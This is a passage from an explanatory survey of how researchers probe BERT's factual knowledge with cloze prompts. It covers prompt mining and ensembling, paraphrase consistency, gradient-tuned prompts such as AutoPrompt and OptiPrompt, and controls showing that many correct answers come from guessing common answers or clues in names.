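which is the prompt's P@1 on the training facts. The simplest approach is to use only the prompt with the highest accuracy. Alternatively, the K best prompts can be combined by averaging the log probabilities they give to each possible answer:

s(y) = (1/K) Σ log P(y | x, t_i).

The final answer is the one with the highest s. In the paper's example, the question is who developed DirectX, a set of programming tools from Microsoft. The table shows BERT's log probabilities for the two leading candidates. With the second prompt, Intel was not among BERT's five listed answers, so its log probability can't be higher than the fifth answer's, −3.19. The averages in the last row were calculated from these figures.

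| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ (handwritten) | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| ___ released the DirectX (mined) | −1.77 | −3.19 at most |
| DirectX is created by ___ (paraphrased) | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Average | −2.07 | −2.18 at most |

With the handwritten prompt alone, BERT's answer is Intel. With the average of all three, it is Microsoft, by a small margin.

Averaging the probabilities themselves, rather than their logarithms, would leave Intel ahead with at least 14.9%, compared with 12.9% for Microsoft, because the handwritten prompt gives Intel about 35%. Averaging the logarithms penalizes Intel much more for being unlikely under the mined prompt. Jiang and colleagues compared both kinds of average and attribute the advantage of logarithms to this penalty.

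A plain average treats a good prompt and a mediocre one alike, so they also learned a weight for each prompt:

s(y) = Σ w_i log P(y | x, t_i), with w_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

The exponentials keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1. Training adjusts the values θ, one per prompt and relation, to make the correct objects of the training facts as probable as possible, while BERT stays frozen. One or two prompts usually get most of the weight. For the manufacturer of a product, "[Y] introduced the [X]" got a weight of 0.59 and "[Y] announced the [X]" got 0.29.

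### How many more facts came out

The table shows the percentage of T-REx facts retrieved, averaged over relations as in LAMA. The handwritten prompts alone score 31.1 with BERT-base and 32.3 with BERT-large.

| Model and prompts | Best single prompt | Average of best three | Learned weights | Any prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, mined | 31.4 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, mined and handwritten | 31.6 | 35.9 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
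| BERT-base, handwritten and its paraphrases | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 47.9 |
| BERT-large, mined and handwritten | 39.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 56.1 |
| BERT-large, handwritten and its paraphrases | 35.9 | 37.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |

For BERT-base, a better single prompt adds 3 points and the weighted combination adds 8.5. The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. With handwritten prompts, BERT-large is 1.2 points ahead of BERT-base, but with the best single prompt for each it is 5.3 points ahead. ERNIE, a model that adds information about entities to BERT, leads BERT-base by 1 point with handwritten prompts and by 4.2 with the weighted combination.

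The last column counts a fact as retrieved if even one of the prompts yields the right answer, so it can overstate what BERT has learned by including answers that are right by chance. Suppose BERT has learned only that a composer was Italian, and outputs one of ten Italian cities at random whenever the wording changes. With ten wordings, the right city would come up at least once 65% of the time, and with forty, almost always. Real prompts often produce the same answer, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with every prompt added. This method also can't be used to look up an unknown fact, because identifying the successful prompt requires the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues present the column as an upper limit on what a perfect combination of their prompts could achieve.

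Rewording made little difference on the birth and death facts of Google-RE. According to *How to Query Language Models?*, the weighted prompts raised BERT-large's score from 10.5 to 11.3. For birth dates, only one prompt retrieved any facts.

### Common answers and rare ones

LAMA's accuracy counts every fact of a relation equally, which Jiang and colleagues call micro-averaging. If 60 of 100 people in a test speak French, 30 Russian and 10 Malayalam, a program that always answers "French" gets 60%. Macro-averaging computes accuracy separately for each answer and averages the results. The same program gets 100% for French and 0% for the other two languages, so its macro accuracy is 33%. On T-REx, which has about 150 different answers per relation, always choosing the most common answer scores 22.0% by the micro average and 2.2% by the macro average.

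Much of the improvement from rewording disappears under the macro average. The best single prompt for BERT-base scores 22.8%, the same as the handwritten prompts. The weighted combination reaches 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the micro average. So the new prompts mainly helped BERT with common answers. This is partly because the researchers chose prompts by how many training facts they got right, which favors prompts that work for the most common answers.

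Some prompts also seem to favour particular answers. For religion, the second-highest weight went to "[Y] tirthankara [X]", which suits only Jainism, where a tirthankara is a revered teacher. The weights may therefore partly reflect which answers are likely, a problem that is more serious for later methods such as AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, which tune the prompt itself. However, guessing from common answers or suggestive names is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues report that weighted prompts still beat handwritten ones by a large margin on a harder version of the test, which excludes facts that a model could guess from the names.

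### One word can be enough

Some of the largest gains in BERT's accuracy came from changing a single word of the prompt, without adding any information about the subject. Replacing "in" with "at" in "[X] plays in [Y] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. In the prompt for a work's country of origin, changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8 points, and "is created in" added 10.0.

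The biggest improvement was on religion, where accuracy rose by 60 points when "[X] who converted to [Y]" replaced "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". *How to Query Language Models?* attributes this to the expected answers being nouns such as "Islam", while the handwritten template calls for an adjective such as "Islamic". BERT may well have given the right religion in the wrong grammatical form, as it did with "dogs" for "dog". Because LAMA averages over 41 relations, fixing this one template raises the overall score by about 1.5 points.

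Jiang and colleagues tested whether the prompts exploited quirks of one model by learning the weights on one model and using them on another. BERT-base scored 40.1 with weights learned on BERT-large, slightly more than the 39.6 with its own. BERT-large dropped from 43.9 to 42.2 with BERT-base's weights, and ERNIE from 43.8 to 40.5. All these scores are far above those for handwritten prompts, so most of the benefit carries over. This could be because the new prompts are clearer or more common English, or because they favour common answers, which are the same for every model.

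### The same question in several forms

Rewording a prompt can make a model lose correct answers as well as gain them. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) therefore asked how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. They built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. It includes some LPAQA prompts, but only those that experts accepted as true paraphrases.

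Consistency is the share of template pairs for a fact that produce the same answer. If three of four templates produce "Amsterdam" and the fourth "Rotterdam", only three of the six pairs agree, so the consistency is 50%. The test uses relations with one right answer per subject and limits the model's choices to the relation's possible objects, such as cities for a birthplace. These restrictions make the task easier than LAMA.

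BERT-large's answers agreed in only 61.1% of pairs of paraphrased templates. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly predicted Amsterdam after "was born in" but predicted Madagascar after "is native to". Agreement was 92% for the relation "capital of" and 44% for "owned by". It was still only 78.7% when two templates had the same key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

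The table shows how much the score depends on the number of templates that have to succeed, in percent of facts.

| Model | LAMA's template succeeds | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest object | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained on more text. BERT-large answers correctly for more than a third of the facts with some wordings but not with others. Requiring every template to succeed doesn't exclude guessing, because a program that always gives the most common answer gives the same answer for every template. BERT-large beats that program by only 6.4 points in the last column. The requirement is also harder to meet for a relation with 20 templates than for one with two.

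Elazar and colleagues looked for an explanation in BERT-large's hidden states at the blank. These mostly grouped by template rather than by subject, but how strongly they grouped was almost unrelated to how consistent the answers were. The distances between whole vectors evidently contain little information about the answer.

They also tried to reduce inconsistency by training BERT-base further on three relations, with a penalty whenever two templates for the same fact led to different probabilities. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts that every template retrieved rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. About half of the gain in consistency came from the additional training alone, since a version without the penalty reached 60.9%. When they kept the penalty but dropped the usual word-prediction training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell sharply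 to 16.9%.

### Explaining the question with examples

Putting answered examples before a question can also make it clearer. In *How to Query Language Models?*, the question "Who does Neuer play for?" could refer to the German goalkeeper's club or his national team. After "Ronaldo plays for Portugal", the national team is the obvious reading. For LAMA, the paper places up to ten completed sentences of the same relation before the one with the blank, without any training.

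On T-REx, ten random examples raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.5% to 42.1%. Ten examples with similar subjects raised it to 44.8%, slightly above the 43.9% reached with the weighted prompts, and required one query instead of about forty. The relations that gained most had vague templates. For example, "[X] is located in [Y]" could be completed with a city, a country or a continent, but LAMA expects a continent. Five examples raised accuracy on this relation by 55.8 points.

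The examples can also contain the answer. For "Rodmarton is a ___", where the right answer is "village", BERT-large's top prediction was "farmer". After the similar example "Nantmor is a village", it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%, but it could have copied the word. A random example about an airport is better evidence that examples help, because it doesn't contain the answer and still made "village" the second prediction, at 14.7%, just behind "town". In the continent relation, most answers are Antarctica, so about seven in ten random examples would contain that word.

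Adding examples to the prompt did not help when the question was already clear. On "[X] is the capital of [Y]", five examples lowered BERT-large's accuracy by 8.6 points, and on Google-RE ten random examples lowered it from 10.5% to 7.4%. A possible explanation in the paper is that BERT predicts many birthplaces from the sound of a name, and that the cities in the examples interfere with these predictions. If so, some of the correct answers retrieved with LAMA's plain template are not evidence of stored facts.

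### The wording of the answer

Most current tests of knowledge don't use cloze prompts. In a common kind of multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option whose tokens have the highest total log probability. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the options affects these scores much as templates affect LAMA scores.

One school science question asks how to identify a mineral. The correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", got −28.9 from a small model and lost to "Weigh the mineral" at −11.6. Under its usual name, "Streak test", the correct answer got −10.6 and won. Their method, ParaEval, has another language model write about five alternative wordings for every option and scores each option by its best one:

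score(option i) = max over wordings j of log P(wording j of option i | question).

ParaEval was tested on two models with a billion parameters each. One was trained on English documents, and the other on the same documents after translation into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1% under standard scoring. With ParaEval, they scored 41.5% and 42.7%. On easy science questions, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. Since the training content was the same, the original gaps probably reflect wording, although translation may also have lost or changed some facts.

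ParaEval can lower a score. On the easy science questions, the English model went from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149. On one question, it first scored the correct answer, "They slow down", above "They speed up". When both were reworded in the form "Their speed decreases", the wrong answer scored slightly higher, so the model's first answer had apparently depended on the phrasing.

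Janeiro and colleagues also tested open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though not the strongest closed models of 2026. The table shows their accuracy in percent on the English version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects.

| Model | Original wording | All options reworded | Only the correct option reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1 | 54.1 | 66.0 |
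| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.6 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 48.6 | 50.0 | 61.4 |

The last two columns show how much counting any successful prompt can inflate scores. Scores rise by 8 to 13 points if only the correct answer gets extra chances, but by about 1 point if the wrong answers get the same chances. The 52.6% for BERT-base resembles the last column, because the correct object gets up to 40 or so chances, with no check on whether a particular wrong object would do as well.

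Wording accounts for less of the difference between languages in these large models. On a harder set of science questions, all four scored 4.0 to 12.2 points higher in English than in Spanish, and ParaEval reduced the gaps by only 1.0 to 2.3 points. The models' training data differed between the languages, so much of the remaining gaps may be real.

### Whether one successful wording is enough

Jiang and colleagues would count a fact as known even if only one wording retrieves it. In their view, a failure with a badly chosen prompt is better evidence about the prompt than about the model. Janeiro and colleagues use the best wording for the same reason, since they want to find out whether the model knows something in any form. A single success is hard to explain except by luck if the model has no information about the fact.

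Elazar and colleagues expect a language model to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Language models are attractive as knowledge bases because people can ask questions in their own words, but this is of little use if the answer changes with the wording. It is also odd to say that BERT-large knows where Pauw was born when it answers "Madagascar" to another phrasing of the same question.

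The choice between these standards can change the conclusion. The gap between Janeiro and colleagues' small English and Spanish models on easy science questions was 4.8 points when they scored each option by the average of its wordings, 0.3 when they used the best wording, and 2.3 when they used the original. The two models may contain the same amount of knowledge, with the English one less affected by unusual phrasing, or the Spanish paraphrases may be less natural.

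Whether BERT gets credit for the fact that Microsoft developed DirectX depends on the rule for combining the three prompts. It passes if one success is enough or if the log probabilities are averaged, but fails if all three prompts have to succeed. It also fails if each company is judged by its best prompt, as in ParaEval, because Intel's best value is −1.06 and Microsoft's is −1.77. This last rule still allows one good wording to reveal a fact, but it scores Intel by its best wording too.

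The right standard depends on how the answer will be used. Someone checking that a model no longer contains a private address should worry if even one wording retrieves it, though thirty others fail. Someone filling a database needs answers that stay the same when the question is reworded, because they don't already have the correct answers and so can't tell which prompt worked.

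## Prompts trained by gradient, and what they learn from their training data

Jiang and colleagues could choose only among wordings found in Wikipedia or produced by a translation program. Two later methods build a prompt from scratch by adjusting it until BERT gives the right answers for a set of training facts. They retrieve many more of LAMA's facts, but a prompt fitted to some facts may also help BERT guess others.

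### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, give every relation a prompt of the form

[X] [T]₁ [T]₂ [T]₃ [T]₄ [T]₅ [MASK].

Each [T] is a trigger token, which can be almost any token in BERT's vocabulary. All subjects of a relation share the same trigger tokens. These start as [MASK], and the search then replaces them one at a time.

Testing every token in one position would take about 30,000 runs of the model for each batch of training facts, so the search uses a cheaper estimate. Let e be the embedding of the current trigger token, and g the gradient of the correct answer's log probability, which measures how fast that log probability changes as each number in e changes. Replacing the token with another one, whose embedding is w, changes the log probability by roughly

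(w − e) · g.

The term e · g is the same for every candidate, so the candidates can be ranked by w · g alone. This takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. Shin and colleagues therefore run the model on the highest-ranked candidates and keep the one that does best. In an invented example, if the estimated gains are 0.9 for "concerto" and 0.7 for "electric" but the actual gains are 0.1 and 0.5, the search picks "electric".

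For training, they collected up to 1,000 facts per relation from T-REx and Wikidata, none of them in LAMA, and set aside a fifth to choose the final prompt. They also excluded proper nouns and all correct answers in the training data from the trigger tokens, so that the search couldn't put a common answer into the prompt.

The resulting prompts are mostly unreadable. One prompt for the genre of music a person plays, filled in for the musician Hall Overton, is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto [MASK]". The word "alto" is obviously related to music, but "fireplace" is not. A prompt for positions in a team contains "striker", "baseman", "defensive" and the word fragment "ediatric".

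BERT-base scored 42.9% on LAMA with five trigger tokens, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated. Zhong and colleagues got 42.2% with the same prompts, probably because they used LAMA's restricted vocabulary.

### OptiPrompt

AutoPrompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. OptiPrompt, the method of Zhong and colleagues, drops this restriction and replaces the trigger tokens with free vectors:

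[X] [V]₁ [V]₂ [V]₃ [V]₄ [V]₅ [MASK].

Each [V] is a list of 768 numbers, the same length as an embedding in BERT-base, and need not match any word. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log P([MASK] = o | prompt for s),

where the sum covers the n training pairs of subject s and object o. If BERT gives the right answer a probability of 50% for one fact and 10% for another, their average loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.50. BERT itself stays frozen, so training changes only 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers for each relation.

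The vectors can start from random values or from a handwritten prompt. LAMA's prompt for citizenship is "[X] is [MASK] citizen", so the first vector starts as the embedding of "is" and the second as the embedding of "citizen", with the blank between them. Training from five random vectors scored 47.6%, and training from the handwritten prompts scored 48.6%. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) also trained vectors as prompts for BERT and for BART, another pre-trained model, and reports large and consistent gains.

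The table shows the percentage of T-REx facts that each kind of prompt retrieves from BERT-base. The LPAQA row uses the best single prompt for each relation, not the weighted combinations.

| Prompts | Capitals (one-to-one) | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| LPAQA | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
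| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

Capitals are the exception, since every tuned prompt does worse on them than the handwritten one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that the search misses those prompts. Capitals also differ from most other relations in LAMA because knowing some countries' capitals barely helps in guessing others, while the training facts for other relations may contain useful hints.

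### Guessing facts without a language model

Zhong and colleagues tested how well LAMA's answers can be predicted from the training facts alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training data scored 17.3%. A similar baseline in the original LAMA study scored 22.0%, but it took the most common answers from the test data.

Their second program, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It gives each possible answer o the score

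P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …,

where P(o) is the share of training facts with that answer and P(w | o) is how often the word w occurs in the names of subjects with that answer. (The paper writes the second factor as P(o | w), but its formula for the counts is the one for P(w | o).) The program adds 1 to every word count so that a word it has never met doesn't reduce the whole product to zero.

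Suppose that 80 of 800 products in the training data are by Honda and 20 by Chevrolet, that every name has three words, and that the vocabulary contains 30,000. "Chevrolet" occurs in all 20 Chevrolet names but in no Honda name, and "Impala" occurs in neither. The scores for "Chevrolet Impala" are then

Chevrolet: 0.025 × 21/30,060 × 1/30,060
Honda: 0.1 × 1/30,240 × 1/30,240.

The classifier scores Chevrolet about 5 times as high as Honda, although Honda is four times as common in the training data. The Impala does not appear in that data, and the classifier has learned only that products with "Chevrolet" in their name tend to be made by Chevrolet.

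This was enough to predict 62.0% of the facts about manufacturers correctly, compared with 8.9% for always giving the most common answer. On membership of organisations, the classifier scored 59.6%, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. It scored 24.6% over all relations and 0.3% on capitals.

### Training prompts on a scrambled BERT

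A prompt might not be able to exploit these patterns the way a simple classifier can. Zhong and colleagues tested this with two random controls, which serve the same purpose as the untrained character network in the number experiments. In the first, they reset all of BERT's parameters to random values. In the second, they reset only the embeddings, which also scrambled the output layer because BERT uses the same vectors for input and output. They trained prompts on both scrambled models with the usual facts. For comparison, they also trained all the parameters of the scrambled models on the same facts.

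The table shows the results on LAMA in percent. The control scores are averages over the paper's results for the 41 relations.

| What was trained | Intact BERT | Random embeddings | All parameters random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| The whole scrambled model | – | 25.8 | 21.0 |

A randomly initialised network contains no facts, so OptiPrompt's 16.6% accuracy on one must come from the training data. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from giving the most common answer, as do about 16 of the 20.3 points scored with random embeddings.

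The rest may partly come from copying. On the relation between an institution and its territory, OptiPrompt scored 42.8% with random embeddings but only 9.6% when the whole model was random. Many answers in this relation are part of the subject's name, as in "Governor of Tasmania", and BERT's intact layers can probably still copy a token from one position to another. If so, these answers depend on an ability to copy that BERT learned in pre-training, not on stored facts about the territories.

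AutoPrompt's zero might suggest that it learns nothing from its training data. More likely, the search simply fails on a random network, because on the intact BERT the same method found prompts for six relations that produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. For the position a person held, the prompt is

[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK].

BERT completes the prompt containing "consecrated" with "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. The rule against using correct answers as trigger tokens excluded "bishop" but not "consecrated". About 27% of the people in the test were bishops, so the prompt scores 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the handwritten one. OptiPrompt also scored 27.2% on the BERT with fully random weights.

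Even LPAQA's readable prompts can have this effect. Changing "[X] has the position of [MASK]" to "[X] has the position of a [MASK]" raised the share of subjects for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. The added "a" makes the sentence more natural, and accuracy doubled to 16.1%, but BERT now answered "bishop" almost twice as often as that was the correct answer.

Subtracting a control score from the real one therefore doesn't give the number of stored facts. A prompt may exploit the training data better with an intact model than with a scrambled one, in which case 48.6 − 16.6 would be too high. But BERT may have stored some of the facts that a scrambled model can predict, and subtraction would discard these.

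### Where the extra correct answers are

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA's 34,039 T-REx facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if the Naive Bayes classifier or either of the two scrambled versions of BERT, after full training, gets it right from the training data, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
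| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 and 8.7. Weighting these figures by the number of easy and hard facts doesn't give the overall gain, because each figure is an average over relations. "Capital of" has one easy fact and "continent" has 705, yet both count equally in the average for easy facts.

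We can use the paper's results for each relation to divide the total gain between easy facts and the rest. If easy facts make up half of a relation and accuracy on them rises by 20 points, they add 10 points to that relation's score. Averaged over the 41 relations, easy facts account for 9.6 points of AutoPrompt's 11.1-point gain (86%) and 12.4 points of OptiPrompt's 17.5-point gain (71%). Averaging over individual facts instead gives 81% and 68%.

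AutoPrompt raised accuracy on the position an athlete plays from 0.5% to 41.7%. It got all 397 easy facts right and none of the 555 hard ones, because its prompt makes BERT answer "midfielder" nearly every time. Neither method beat the handwritten prompt's 21.1% on birthplaces, where no single answer is nearly as common.

AutoPrompt gets about 770 more of the hard facts right than the handwritten prompts do, and OptiPrompt about 2,000 more. Some of these gains come from correcting a mismatch in grammar. The handwritten citizenship prompt calls for an adjective, but LAMA expects the name of a country. For the Norwegian politician Jens Evensen, for example, BERT answered "Danish". That prompt scored zero, and the citizenship relation accounts for about 320 of AutoPrompt's 770 extra hard facts.

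Tuning helped in other examples. BERT predicted that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in "London" with the handwritten and LPAQA prompts, "Copenhagen" with AutoPrompt and "Oslo", the right answer, with OptiPrompt. For the Canadian politician William Lyon Mackenzie King, only OptiPrompt produced "Ottawa". But tuning also replaced correct answers with wrong ones. LPAQA's prompt placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in "Europe", while both gradient methods placed it in Antarctica, the most common continent in the data.

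### What this does to the lower bound

The lower-bound argument assumes that every correct answer comes from the model, not the prompt. Tuning the prompt breaks this assumption. The "bishop" prompt gets 243 facts right with answers that don't depend on the subject. OptiPrompt's 48.6% is therefore not a lower bound on the share of LAMA's facts that BERT-base holds, and it doesn't support the claim that this share is 6.4 points higher than AutoPrompt had shown.

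Handwritten prompts avoid this problem, although BERT can still guess with them. Tuned prompts probably also retrieve some facts that handwritten ones miss. OptiPrompt beats AutoPrompt by 6.3 points on hard facts, almost as much as its 7.4-point lead on easy ones, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from training data and at eliciting facts from the model.

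The 33.0% on hard facts can't simply replace the old bound, however. Zhong and colleagues point out that a hard fact is only one that their three models failed to predict, and a better model might predict it from the same training data. The "bishop" prompt, for example, gets 2.1% of the 471 hard facts about positions right (about ten people) by giving everyone the same answer. Conversely, excluding the easy facts leaves out some that BERT may know, since the handwritten prompts get 41.5% of the easy facts right without any tuning.

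The controls are more useful for comparing models. On facts whose answers are single tokens in several models, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with BERT-base and 52.7% with BERT-large. With random parameters, BERT-large scored slightly lower than BERT-base, 19.3% against 19.9%, which suggests that its lead doesn't come from being better at learning from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues therefore think BERT-large may store 1 or 2% more of the facts.

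### Learned prompts on larger models

A prompt for a larger model can itself hold far more information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector before the input of a frozen model and adjusted it until the model reproduced a given text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book, with at least 99% of them correct. Part of this result comes from the model's ability to predict English, so they repeated the test with randomly drawn words, and one vector still held 792 tokens. With Pythia-160M, which is close to BERT-base in size, one vector held 65.

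The result with random words is a kind of control, since the model cannot have learned the sequence beforehand. It shows that a learned prompt can store content, but not that prompts trained to retrieve facts do so. Memorising the training facts wouldn't directly help OptiPrompt, because none of them are in the test. A pattern that also holds for new subjects does help, and storing one common answer in the prompt takes far less space than storing 65 tokens.

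Learned vectors can also change how a model works through a problem. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained 256 vectors to make a model with 20 billion parameters imitate, on mathematics, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. The vectors could not be read as words, and written instructions with the same intent didn't have the same effect.

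Dependence on the training data is sometimes visible in readable prompts. According to *TextReg* (2026), automatic methods that rewrite instructions for language models tend to add more and more rules for special cases, and the resulting prompts do worse on inputs unlike those in the training data. Such methods are useful for closed models because AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt need access to a model's parameters to compute gradients.

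Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, removed all the hints from the training facts. They trained models instead of a prompt, mostly using Pythia-410M, with checks on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The facts were invented capitals of invented countries, with 2,000 candidate capitals for 2,000 countries, so there was no common answer to learn.

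All models learned 1,000 new capitals from plain statements such as "The capital of X is Y". Some had first been trained on other prompts, such as "Name the capital of A:", for 1,000 different countries. The test used two prompt forms that appeared in neither stage, including "- Capital of X:". Models without the earlier training gave the right capital for 1.2% of these test prompts, although they completed the plain statement almost perfectly. Models whose earlier training used correct facts reached 98.5%.

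When every country in the practice data was paired with another country's capital, accuracy was still 68.1%. The false answers could not have taught the model the new capitals, so the practice must have helped it retrieve what it learned from the statements. This result isn't strictly comparable with the one for correct practice data, because the false facts came in only one form and the correct ones in five. Accuracy was 94.4% when the model practiced on currencies instead of capitals. A gain from training examples can therefore come from better retrieval, as Shin and colleagues had assumed for AutoPrompt, but this is much harder to establish with LAMA's uneven answers.

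*Bits That Count* uses excess description length to measure how many bits of generalisable information a model learns from its training examples. Bringing out an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap.

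By that standard, OptiPrompt's 3,840 numbers per relation are plenty. But even if a prompt held only a little information, its correct answers would not prove that BERT had already stored the facts. Picking out Antarctica from seven continents takes less than 3 bits, and always answering "Antarctica" gets 72% of LAMA's continent facts right.

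## Correct answers reached by guessing

Unlike prompts made by AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, a handwritten prompt cannot learn common answers from training facts. But BERT may still answer it correctly without having stored the fact, because the subject's name, the template or a nearby word can suggest the answer. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built separate tests for each of these clues.

### Clues in the name

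*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) asked BERT-base for the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT answered "French" for Jean Marais, "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, "English" for Annick Alane and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. LAMA would count the answer for Marais as a known fact. The other four answers suggest that BERT guessed from the sound of the names, so it may have been right about Marais only because Jean is a typical French name.

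To measure how much such names help, Poerner and colleagues used two filters to remove facts with helpful names from LAMA's Google-RE and T-REx data. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

The string-match filter deletes a fact if the subject's name contains the correct answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". It removes 12% of all facts, but 81% of facts about manufacturers, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]", and 75% of facts about what something is named after.

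The person-name filter uses BERT to find facts that can be guessed from a person's name. To test the fact that Jean Marais's native language is French, it splits his name at the space and puts each part into a prompt like "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". If "French" is among BERT's top three answers for either part, the filter deletes the fact. For other relations, "city" or "country" replaces "language" in the prompt. The researchers applied this filter to seven relations about people, including birthplace and nationality. It removed 58% of the facts about native languages. Tommy Nilsson's was one of them, because BERT's first answer for "Nilsson" was Swedish.

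The table shows P@1 in percent, averaged over relations. The last column gives results for E-BERT-replace, a version of BERT-base that receives a vector for the person or thing in place of the name. Poerner and colleagues took these vectors from a model trained on Wikipedia's text and links, and fitted a linear function to convert them into BERT's embedding space.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with vectors for names |
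|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| After the string-match filter | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT-base loses 9 points, mostly to the string-match filter, while E-BERT-replace's score hardly changes. The deleted questions are apparently easier only for a model that can read the name. If they were easier because they were about better-known people and products, which BERT is more likely to have stored, E-BERT-replace should lose points too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Wikipedia vectors may contain facts that BERT lacks.

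The LAMA-UHN score is an imprecise measure of how many facts BERT has stored. The filters delete a fact whether or not BERT has stored it, and BERT may well have learned who makes the Apple Watch. They also miss some clues, because the person-name filter finds only associations that one particular prompt brings out and doesn't cover the names of towns or companies. BERT could still guess that a village is in Poland because its name looks Polish.

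### Default answers

A template can favour certain answers regardless of the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this by giving BERT-large the same templates with different subjects. They built WIKI-UNI, a set of Wikidata facts covering LAMA's 41 T-REx relations. Within each relation, every answer occurs equally often. The table compares the two sets, in percent of facts.

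| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Most common correct answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Five most common correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| BERT-large's five most common predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large's predictions that are correct | 30.4 | 16.5 |

On WIKI-UNI, BERT's five most frequent predictions for a relation still make up half of its output, although the five most common correct answers cover less than 8% of the facts. For each relation, Cao and colleagues also compared how often BERT predicted each answer on the two sets. The correlation was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were handwritten or came from LPAQA or AutoPrompt.

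The researchers then removed the subject altogether. Given "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", BERT can use only the template to fill the second blank. For more than half of the relations, its probabilities for that blank had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions on WIKI-UNI. The researchers describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the template determines a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

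But these correlations compare totals, which can be similar even if the subject matters a great deal for individual facts. A program that gave one fixed answer per relation could get at most 1.7% right on WIKI-UNI, while BERT gets 16.5%. Most of BERT's correct answers on that set must therefore depend on the subject, although BERT may have inferred some of them from names such as "Fiat Multipla". The fall from 30.4% to 16.5% also has more than one possible cause. Default answers are less useful on WIKI-UNI, but the set also contains more rare answers, and BERT may have learned fewer facts about those.

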